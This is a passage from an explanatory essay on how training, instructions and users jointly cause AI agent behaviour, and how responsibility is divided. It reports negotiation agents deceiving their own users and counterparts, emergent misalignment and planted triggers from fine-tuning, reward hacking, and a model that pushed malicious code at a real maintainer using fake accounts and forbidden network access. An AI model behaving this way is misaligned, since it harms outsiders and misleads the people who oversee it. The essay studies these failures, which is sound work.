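| **Selling a bicycle** | +20.1% | −0.6% |
| **Average of all seven games** | +19.0% | +1.7% |

In the service contract game, where an engineer and a manager negotiate pay and duration, a user helped Haiku and hurt Sonnet, and both effects were statistically significant. The two effects would have opposite signs on any scale, so this is one of the clearest interactions between a model and its user. Someone who tested only Sonnet might conclude from its average that users hardly affect payouts.

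Pan and colleagues also tested what the user contributed. A passive user, who answered every question with a fixed message such as "I'll leave it to you", made no difference to payouts (−0.3%). A user who took part in the first conversation and was passive after that raised them by 7.0%, about half of the full effect. So users influenced the result both through what they told the agent at the start and through what they said later. Project Deal could measure only the first kind, because its participants couldn't speak to their agents once trading began.

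The gain seems to come partly from bolder opening offers, as with the ruby. Agents with users made more aggressive opening offers on average, and opening offers correlated strongly with payouts. Both arrangements used the same preferences, so the gain did not come from users wanting something easier to get.

The user also affected the agents' behavior in ways that payouts did not show. With a user present, agents misled or improperly pressured the other side about twice as often, for example by threatening to turn to other buyers who did not exist. In 14.3% of games, they also misbehaved toward their own user. One agent told its user that it would finalize a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Games without a user offer no comparison for this second kind of behavior, because the agent has no user to mislead. But misconduct also persisted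 with the passive user, who had no effect on payouts, so an experiment that recorded only payouts would have found that a passive user has no influence.

### When people choose their own model

Project Deal assigned models to people at random, and the MIT competition gave everyone the same one. Outside experiments, people and companies choose their own models. If those who write good instructions also tend to pay for better models, the two causes are correlated, as genes and home environments are in families. None of these studies measured whether this happens, but we can calculate how it would affect the estimates.

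Suppose that the stronger model earns any seller $2.68 more per item, as in Project Deal, and that good instructions earn $5 more than poor ones, whatever the model. Half of all sellers write good instructions. If 80% of them use the stronger model, and only 20% of the others do, then 80% of the stronger model's users write good instructions, compared with 20% of the weaker model's users. Comparing the two groups gives a gap of

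$$2.68 + (0.8 - 0.2) \times 5 = 5.68,$$

more than twice the real effect of the model. The opposite pattern is also possible. People who struggle to write instructions may buy the stronger model to make up for it, and if the percentages were reversed, the gap would be $2.68 - 3 = -0.32$. A company that looked only at its sales records would conclude that the stronger model was slightly worse.

Assigning models at random removes this distortion, but when models and instructions interact, the average gain can differ from the gain that further upgrades would bring. Suppose the stronger model adds $4 per item for people with detailed instructions and $1 for people with vague ones, and there are equally many of each. A random trial would correctly measure an average gain of $2.50. But if people already choose well, those with detailed instructions already have the stronger model, and upgrading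 everyone else would add only $1 per item.

It isn't clear how well people can choose a model. Project Deal's participants rated deals made by Opus and by Haiku as equally fair, which suggests they would have had trouble telling from their own deals which model suited them. They might go by price or reputation instead. People may also adapt their instructions to the model they have. Participants in *Agentic Interactions* could practice before submitting their prompts, so their final wording may partly reflect how one model responded. If a researcher ran the same prompts on a better model, the results would leave out anything participants could have gained by practicing with it.

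Bronevetsky's notes suggest that as AI agents get more training in negotiation, their behavior may depend less on how people phrase their instructions and more on what they ask for. This would change the interaction itself, and the 63% would probably fall for people who all want the same thing. It could rise again among people with different goals, as in Project Deal, where one participant asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck and another asked for one that would buy itself a present.

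Vaccaro and colleagues picked GPT-4o-mini for its obedience, which is the only documented case in these studies of someone choosing a model to suit the instructions. To learn how often users make such choices, a researcher could ask people to write their instructions and name the model they want, then assign models at random. Comparing people who got their choice with people who didn't would show whether those who want the stronger model also gain the most from it.

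## Experiments that change training and then vary the instructions

Comparing ready-made models can't show what training alone does, but a researcher can get much closer by fine-tuning copies of one model in different ways and giving every copy the same prompts. **Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model. Because the copies start out identical, this is like changing one gene in some cuttings of a plant and leaving the other cuttings alone.

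### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers sometimes train a model specifically to change how instructions affect it. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described an **instruction hierarchy**, a rule for which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. Developers teach this rule by training the model on conversations that contain such conflicts and rewarding it for following the higher-ranking instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the system prompt first, followed by the user, earlier conversation and tool results. In its example, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organization, so the agent should not send them when it reads an email that asks for them. Developers fix the ranks during training, and *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn fewer than five, so it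 is unclear how they would handle more.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules combine this ranking with permissions, so users can change only what the operator leaves open. Under Anthropic's constitution, an operator can give users as much latitude as it has itself, but no more.

Rules like these are non-additive by design. Imagine a model that follows them perfectly and deletes files without asking only if the operator's system prompt allows it and the user requests it. In 100 runs, it deletes 100 files if both conditions hold and none if only one or neither does. The interaction is 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 100. No change of scale could remove it, because three of the four results are equal and the fourth is not. If the effects of the two instructions added up, a user could overcome an operator's ban by insisting strongly enough.

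Users may not know which of their instructions can have any effect. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that a user's instructions operate under platform and operator instructions that the user cannot see or change.

### How well six models kept to the ranking

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking with pairs of requirements that no reply could satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words and writing fewer than 50. The researchers combined six such pairs with 100 writing tasks, putting one requirement in the system prompt and the other in the user's message with the task. They also ran every combination with the two requirements swapped, for a total of 1,200 test cases. A program checked which requirement each reply met.

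| Model | Follows a requirement given alone | Follows the system prompt in a conflict | Same, if the system prompt adds "You must always follow this constraint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

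All six models could follow the requirements, but none reliably put the system prompt first. Because each requirement appeared in each position equally often, a model that ignored the ranking would follow the system prompt in half of the replies that met exactly one requirement. GPT-4o mini did so in 47.5% of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23.6% and Qwen-7B in 14.4%. The last two followed the user's message more often, possibly because it also contained the task.

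The last column shows an interaction between model and instruction. The added sentence raised GPT-4o's figure by 17 points and Llama-70B's by 18, but Qwen-7B's by less than 2.

The two GPT models did best, and when they remarked on the conflict, they almost never then followed the user's requirement. Geng and colleagues think this is probably due to OpenAI's priority training. That is plausible, but the GPT models differ from the others in many ways, and the researchers did not compare one model before and after such training.

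Geng and colleagues also put both requirements into a single message and attributed them to sources of different status: a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. GPT-4o mini sided with the higher-status source 70% to 78% of the time, and Qwen-7B 54% to 66%. The researchers conclude that models absorb social hierarchies in pretraining and that these influence behavior more than the system and user roles do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results support this less well. It sided with the majority of experts 62% of the time, but with the CEO only 32% and with *Nature* only 37%.

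These models date from 2024, and a conflict over word counts is very different from one over safety. More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the boundary between system prompt and user brittle in proprietary models, and says that a model can give the user's request too much weight internally. It relies partly on Geng's study, though, so it isn't fully independent evidence. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset for improving priority training on the most capable models, which suggests that its makers saw room for improvement.

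### Narrow training and hidden triggers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This spread from one narrow bad behavior to many others is called **emergent misalignment**. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 20% of responses for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

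Betley's group also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions. The assistant's answers were identical in the two datasets, so the instructions in the training data affected what the models learned.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models in several ways that seemed to prevent emergent misalignment. They then asked the models the usual questions with and without a cue that resembled the training data, and found that the methods had not fully prevented it.

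| Model and fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chats | under 0.4% | 22.3% (told to answer as a Python string) |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% (same cue) |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% (told the answer is for a class) |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | near 0% | 0.41% (told to answer as a Python string) |
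| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | up to 8.7% (a question about a fishing trip) |

The cues are harmless, and GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers when told to answer as a Python string. In the top row, neither the fine-tuning nor the cue did much alone, so nearly all of the 22.3% comes from their interaction. With the cue, overall rates of misaligned answers rose as the proportion of insecure code increased, but on some individual questions they peaked at an intermediate mixture and then fell.

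When the cue is rare, training can account for very little of the variance even if there would be no misaligned answers without it. Suppose that half of all runs use the fine-tuned copy, and that the rate of misaligned answers is 22% for that copy with the cue and zero otherwise. Training accounts for a third of the variance between cells if half of the prompts contain the cue, but for only 0.5% if 1% of them do.

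An attacker can also plant such a trigger deliberately. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code whose requests contained a special string, and 6,000 pieces of secure code whose requests did not. The model gave misaligned answers only when a prompt contained the string. In Dubiński's experiments, the trigger was an incidental feature of the data that nobody had chosen, such as fish or Python formatting.

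### An instruction that changes what training teaches

The finding about code for teaching suggested a method called **inoculation prompting**. If an instruction in the training data can explain away bad behavior, a developer could add one on purpose. The developer puts an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait before the training examples that show it, fine-tunes the model, and removes the instruction before use.

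Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on answers to math problems that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to respond in Spanish, the model later answered in capitalized English 75% of the time, although its fine-tuning data contained no such answers. When the instruction was to use capitals, it later answered in Spanish with normal capitalization 96% of the time. In both tests, the system prompt asked for concise answers. Without that request, the 75% fell to 35%, so the effect of the training depended on a few words in the test prompt.

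They also put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment. In all three cases, the models were far less misaligned when tested without the sentence. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a sharper contrast for **reward hacking**, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Two models cheated almost every time with the training instruction present and almost never after the researchers removed it.

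Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, explain why this might work. Let $T$ be how strongly a model shows a trait, on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that fine-tuning under an instruction brings the trait to the level in the training examples, $T^*$, and that the untrained model already shows it at level $T_{\text{prompted}}$ when it gets the same instruction. Training then has to add only the difference. The change that remains after the developer removes the instruction is

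$$\Delta = k\,(T^* - T_{\text{prompted}}),$$

where $k$ is the effect of training without the instruction divided by its effect with the instruction. If the examples score 80 for brevity and the instruction alone already brings the untrained model to 80, there is nothing left to learn, so $\Delta$ is zero. If the instruction brings it only to 30, training adds 50 with the instruction and $50k$ without it. When $k$ is 1, training shifts the trait by the same amount whether or not the instruction is there, so the two are additive on this scale.

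The formula predicts that the best inoculation is the instruction that most strongly elicits the trait from the untrained model. In four experiments, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction elicited the trait before training and how well it worked as an inoculation. In a fifth, none of the instructions elicited the trait from the untrained model, so this way of choosing one failed. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" reduced it much less.

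They then measured $k$ directly by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini to give answers with traits such as playfulness and brevity. They rated eight traits in four combinations of training data and instruction, which gave 32 comparisons. The values of $k$ were consistently close to 1, and somewhat lower for the largest effects. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that the effects of training and an instruction can be additive.

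Dubiński's models behave differently. For GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code, the effect of training was under 0.4 points without the cue and 22.3 with it, so the equivalent ratio is below 0.02. This may be because Wichers and colleagues trained on general requests that resembled their test questions, whereas the insecure code appeared only in requests for code. A model can learn to associate such data with one kind of context, and test questions without the cue would then fall outside it.

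Inoculation has the same weakness. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could bring misalignment back in a model they had inoculated against it. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that makes GPT-4.1 claim to be Adolf Hitler in 31% of its replies when asked its name in a particular format. They inoculated ten copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, four copies never made the claim and three made it at most 1% of the time. With the instruction restored, the rate was nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", raised it substantially.

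The copies were fine-tuned with the same data and settings and differed only in the randomness of that process, but they reacted differently to prompts. Given the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. A developer who tests one copy has therefore measured only that copy's norm of reaction, and a second run of the same training could produce a different one.

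When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself, the inoculation instruction brought back misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Instructions similar or opposite to the inoculation instruction brought back none. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

### Looking for a shared unit inside the model

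Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied why some prompts bring a trait back and others don't. They inoculated Qwen models with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence. The smaller model then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with that sentence, though some of the 48.1% may be plain obedience, since the sentence asks for malice. They then compared many prompts by their **activations**, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. Prompts whose activations were closer to those of the training examples brought back more misalignment, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Similarity of wording and meaning, measured by a separate program, had correlations of only 0.67 and 0.51. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues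 (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning can predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards.

Prompts and fine-tuning seem to affect behavior partly through the same internal quantities. This bears on Sober's condition of a common currency, meaning a shared unit in which both causes act. Two experiments show the link more directly by changing the activations themselves. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations before any fine-tuning. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model without fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) induced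 misalignment rates of up to 62% by changing single internal features, and brought misaligned models back to nearly normal in the same way.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, worked out how such changes combine with the text of a prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things, where one answer fitted a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They varied two causes: the number of examples in the prompt that already answered in the persona's style (up to 128), and the strength of **activation steering**, which adds a fixed vector to the activations to push the model toward the persona. If $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, their formula is

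$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The left side is the **log-odds**, which is zero when $p$ is 50% and rises or falls without limit as $p$ approaches 100% or 0%. $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of the steering, and $b$ is the model's inclination without examples or steering. The researchers estimated $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ from the data. No term contains both $m$ and $N$, so the effects of steering and examples add in log-odds. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

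The formula lets us calculate how many examples have the same effect as a given amount of steering, though the two causes are very different. They resemble the two gunners who load powder into one cannon. The formula fails if the steering is too strong, and in some models steering had no clear effect. It describes averages over many questions, not single answers.

The formula doesn't cover training, because Bigelow and colleagues never changed the weights. The effects of training and the prompt would be additive if training changed only $b$. But training also determines $\gamma$, how strongly each example counts, and a change in $\gamma$ would make training and the prompt interact. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) cites findings that fine-tuning a model on a task can make it worse at learning from examples in a prompt, which suggests that training can change $\gamma$.

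Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give a reason to expect departures from additivity even for a fixed model. They studied how a model's preference for its own answer changes when a tool or a user proposes another one. In log-odds, the result is the original preference multiplied by a weight, plus a push toward the proposed answer. If the preference and the push were additive, the weight would be 1. On arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested, and higher when the proposal came from a user than from a tool. So if training had raised a model's preference for an answer by 2 units of log-odds, only 0.4 to 1.3 of those units would remain once someone suggested a different answer. This is an inference from their formula, because Kawada and Kellis compared finished models and did not train any.

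Dubiński's results are clearly not additive in percentages, but they could be additive in log-odds. For the fine-tuned GPT-4o, the cue raised the rate of misaligned answers from under 0.4% to 22.3%, which multiplies the odds by at least 71. Additivity in log-odds would require the cue to multiply the original model's odds by the same factor. If the original model gave a misaligned answer once in 100,000 times, the cue would raise that to about 71 in 100,000. A sample of 800 answers would then more likely than not contain no misaligned ones, so an observed rate of zero is compatible with additivity in log-odds.

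*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) is better evidence because its starting rate was not zero. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, the model gave misaligned answers to questions outside that subject 2% of the time under each of four prompts, a default and three that contained cues. After fine-tuning, the rate was higher under all three cue prompts than under the default. If the cues made no difference before fine-tuning, additivity on any scale implies that they should make none afterwards.

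Other work measures training and prompts on the same scale without testing whether their effects are additive. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) scores each training example by how much a chosen system prompt shifts a model's log-odds toward the preferred answer. Training on high-scoring examples gives models the trait that the prompt describes, even when a different model did the scoring. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares learning from a prompt with learning from fine-tuning in units of information, and gives conditions under which each works better. It treats the two as alternatives, so it doesn't measure how much each contributes to an act when they operate together.

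### Whether additivity in log-odds would divide one act

Suppose that training and instructions were perfectly additive in log-odds. In the invented table of file deletions, Model A deletes 2 files per 100 runs with a plain request, which is a log-odds of −3.892. Switching to Model B raises this to 10 per 100, an increase of 1.695, and telling Model A not to stop and ask does the same. If we make both changes, additivity gives

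$$-3.892 + 1.695 + 1.695 = -0.502,$$

or about 38 deletions per 100 runs, instead of the 50 in the table. The two changes supplied equal amounts of the increase in log-odds, 1.695 each, and this time no interaction is left over.

Equal effects on the log-odds do not show that the developer and the user are each responsible for half of a deletion. The objection to dividing additive deletions applies to additive log-odds too, because the equal amounts are only comparisons with Model A under a plain request. A physicist can compare an electric field with no field, but training has no comparable zero. An untrained network has random weights and produces gibberish, so it has no tendency to delete files or to leave them alone.

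The choice of starting point can even reverse the sign of the training effect. Given a plain request, Model C deletes 12 files per 100, a log-odds of −1.992. Model B's log-odds are 0.205 lower, so its training reduces deletion relative to Model C, even though the same training increases deletion in the other comparison.

The number of deletions doesn't divide equally either. Going from 2 to 38 adds 36 deletions, but each change alone would add only 8. The other 20 appear only when both changes are present, even though the log-odds add up neatly. Log-odds also describe a tendency over many runs, not the outcome of a single run, in which the file is either deleted or not.

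A shared scale would still be useful for comparing differences. If a developer found that a fine-tuning run and a sentence in the system prompt each shifted a model's log-odds of deleting a file by 1.7, the developer could say that the sentence cancelled the run's effect if the shifts were in opposite directions, or doubled it if they were in the same direction. The comparison would hold only for that model, starting point and kind of request, and the developer would have to repeat the measurement after the next round of training.

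## Assigning causes for a single incident

Complaints and lawsuits are usually about a single run, in which the file is already gone. Investigators can rerun such an incident with one factor changed to estimate how much difference that factor made. Members of the public can also say who they think caused it, and a court can decide who pays, but these judgments are easy to mistake for measurements of causation.

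### Replaying an attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well several models could break into simulated computer networks. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a software project maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and it used fake accounts to press for approval. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm.

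The incident has several possible causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. It also says that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Some of the tests also contained mistakes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in some of them, the instructions prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions.

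Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, because the full history no longer fits in its context window. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the responses from websites and tools.

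When the researchers stopped Mythos 5 and asked, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it still continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications in place. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

At this point in this task, telling Mythos 5 that its target was real made no detectable difference to how often it attacked, but also forbidding the attack cut the rate from 100% to 12%. We usually can't draw conclusions about the original run from replays, but the rate without the prohibition was so close to 100% that, if the replay was faithful, the prohibition would probably have prevented the original attack too. If the model had attacked in only half of the replays without the prohibition, we couldn't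 tell whether the prohibition would have changed the original run.

The 25 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 86%, so the clarifications may have had a small effect. They may also have weakened the model's inclination without measurably lowering a rate that was already at its ceiling. Nobody tried the prohibition without the clarifications, so we can't say whether it would have worked alone. Järviniemi and colleagues note that limits on scope usually arrive in a system prompt or a user's message, where a model might give them more weight than in a summary of its own work. They also began the replay when the attack was well under way. XenoSpectrum reports that recognizing harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

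The replay also deliberately left out one possible cause, the model's own misleading notes. Mythos 5's original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. The researchers replaced these with neutral terms in every version, including those with no clarifications, so the replay doesn't show how much the original wording contributed to what the model did next.

A cause's preventable fraction is the share of attacks that would not have happened without it. This is 88% for the missing prohibition and 100% for internet access, which the model needed to reach a real maintainer. It is also 100% for the choice of model, since replacing Mythos 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 prevented every attack in the replay. The three figures add up to 288%, so none of them can be used as a share of the blame.

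Faulty reasoning may explain why the clarifications failed. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking not. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a planted target, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that let the model carry on. They suspect that training rewarded such reasoning because it helped models finish tasks. They call their evidence for this relatively indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. Testing the idea would require training two copies of the model that differ only in whether training rewarded such reasoning, which AISI cannot do.

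### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 simulated security tests in which a model could attack an uninvolved outsider, and ran eight models on them.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
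| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse with each release. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may explain part of its improvement, and AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized a test. If so, training and test awareness are **confounded** because both changed between the old and new models, so comparing the models can't separate their effects.

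Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test, and otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did. For test awareness alone to explain its overall attack rate of 0.3%, it would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs. That is high but not absurd. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, yet when the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it named alignment in 45% of its answers. Either the question suggested the idea, or models suspect more than they write down.

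The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to use the newer models, because their training could lower the attack rate in two ways. It could make a model less willing to attack strangers, which would help in ordinary use, or better at spotting tests, which would not. A test can separate these effects only if the model can't tell it is being tested.

Other differences also distort the comparison. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may be higher than it would be against real targets. Opus 4.8 ran out of context before the end of 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% may be too low. GPT-5.5's clean record looks less reassuring because its main reason for stopping was that the attack was hard to carry out.

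### Which version of the system to rerun

Investigators also have to decide which version of a system to rerun. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot how to register to vote and where to vote, and finds that a third of the answers are wrong.

The company behind the chatbot objects that some safeguards were off because the tester used the developer interface, which programmers use to build their own products on the model. Voters use the company's website, where those safeguards are on.

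In agent terms, this is a dispute about the harness. Asking the same model the same questions through both interfaces in the same week would settle it. If the error rates are close, the safeguards make little difference to these answers, and the company can't blame the interface for the errors. How close the rates need to be depends on the number of questions. With 50 questions per interface and an error rate around one in three, a real gap of 10 percentage points could easily go unnoticed.

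Even if the gap were large, the tester's figure would still be right for a business that builds a voting guide on the developer interface without adding safeguards, but not for a voter who uses the website.

### Whom people hold responsible

When people judge a single incident without replaying it, they consider more than the difference each party made. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts after a user asks it for something. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them, and how much blame it deserved. The parties' ratings did not have to add up to 100.

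In the first study, 50 people read about a user who simply asked an AI to make money, which the AI chose to do by hacking. They rated the AI at 80 for causing the losses and the user at 42. The second study, with 159 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Who decided what | Caused the losses: user / AI | Blame: user / AI | Could foresee: user / AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose both the goal and the hacking | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 81 / 52 |
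| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 42 / 69 |
| AI chose both | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 41 / 69 |

People shifted responsibility to the AI as soon as it chose the means. Letting it also choose the goal made almost no further difference.

Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average estimates were 24 out of 100 without the user and 22 without the AI, which were not significantly different. So participants thought the user and the AI had affected the likelihood of the losses about equally, but they still rated the user 20 points higher for causing the losses and 40 points higher for blame. Their ratings of causation evidently also reflected something else, such as intention, control or the breaking of a rule.

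Causation ratings also depended on whether the hacker was a human or an AI. When 160 other people read stories with the roles reversed, so that an AI gave the order and a human did the hacking, they rated the human hacker at 84, compared with 62 for the AI that had done the same act.

Adding the AI's developer to the story left the ratings of the AI largely unchanged but lowered those of the user, who had done much the same as before. Participants judged the developer about equally whether it knew from its own tests that the system could attack banks and released it anyway, or never ran the tests.

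In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, participants rated the user's causation at 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system. The user's conduct doesn't explain that drop, and participants could rate every party as high as they liked.

The comparison is weakened because the two groups were recruited separately, not assigned at random to one description or the other. All the stories also concern hacked bank accounts. But a 26-point drop is large and suggests that a user's apparent share of the causation can depend on how finely a storyteller divides up everyone else.

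### How courts divide liability

Courts face the same problem with money at stake, and they generally don't try to solve it by measuring causation. The leading American summary of the rules is *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000), by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement is not a statute, but courts often follow it. It first separates harm that a court can divide by cause from harm that a court can't.

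Harm is **divisible** if the evidence gives a reasonable basis for working out how much of it each person's conduct caused separately. An earlier edition of the *Restatement* gives the example of cattle from several owners that trample a neighbor's crop. A court can divide the loss in proportion to the number of cattle each owner had, assuming each animal did about the same damage. The cattle are a common unit, like the two gunners' powder.

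In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted a division of this kind for a polluted site in California. Two railroads owned 19% of the land, the polluting business used their part for 45% of the time it operated, and about two thirds of the contamination that needed cleaning up involved chemicals spilled there. The trial judge multiplied the three figures to get about 6%, increased the result by half to allow for error, and made the railroads pay 9% of the cost. This calculation makes sense only if pollution builds up roughly evenly over land and time.

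Harm is **indivisible** if there is no basis for dividing it among its causes. When an agent deletes one file because its developer trained it to keep going and its user told it not to stop and ask, each cause was necessary for the whole loss. Under the *Restatement*, the jury then gives each party a percentage of *responsibility* based on how risky its conduct was, what it knew or intended, and how strong the causal connection was between its conduct and the harm.

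The official commentary explains that last factor in terms of how remote the conduct was from the harm, when the conduct happened, and how well the harm matched the risk that the conduct created. It does not describe the factor as a share of causation, though the factor may look like one. Causation is decided first, as a yes-or-no question, and only a party that was a cause of the harm can receive a percentage.

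Suppose a jury finds that a lost file was worth $10,000 and assigns 60% of the responsibility to the developer, 10% to the operator and 30% to the user. If the file belonged to the user, the user's 30% is normally deducted from the award, leaving $7,000. If it belonged to somebody else, the result depends on the state. Under **several liability**, each party pays only its share, so the owner loses $3,000 if the user has no money. Under **joint and several liability**, the owner can collect all $10,000 from the developer, which then has to recover $4,000 from the operator and the user. American states disagree about which rule is fairer, and the *Restatement* sets out five alternatives instead of choosing one.

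The European Union imposes joint and several liability for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, replaces one from 1985 and counts software as a product. Its preamble says that providers of AI systems should count as manufacturers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside commercial activity.

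The directive would cover only some of the harm that AI agents do. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes, so a firm that lost its accounts would have to rely on other law. The claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, but the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must presume them.

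When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a company's liability, but the injured person's own fault may. So a user's reckless instruction could reduce what the user recovers from the developer, but not what an injured stranger recovers. The instruction has the same causal effect in both cases, but the legal result differs because liability rules determine who should bear the loss.

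### Are the percentages arbitrary?

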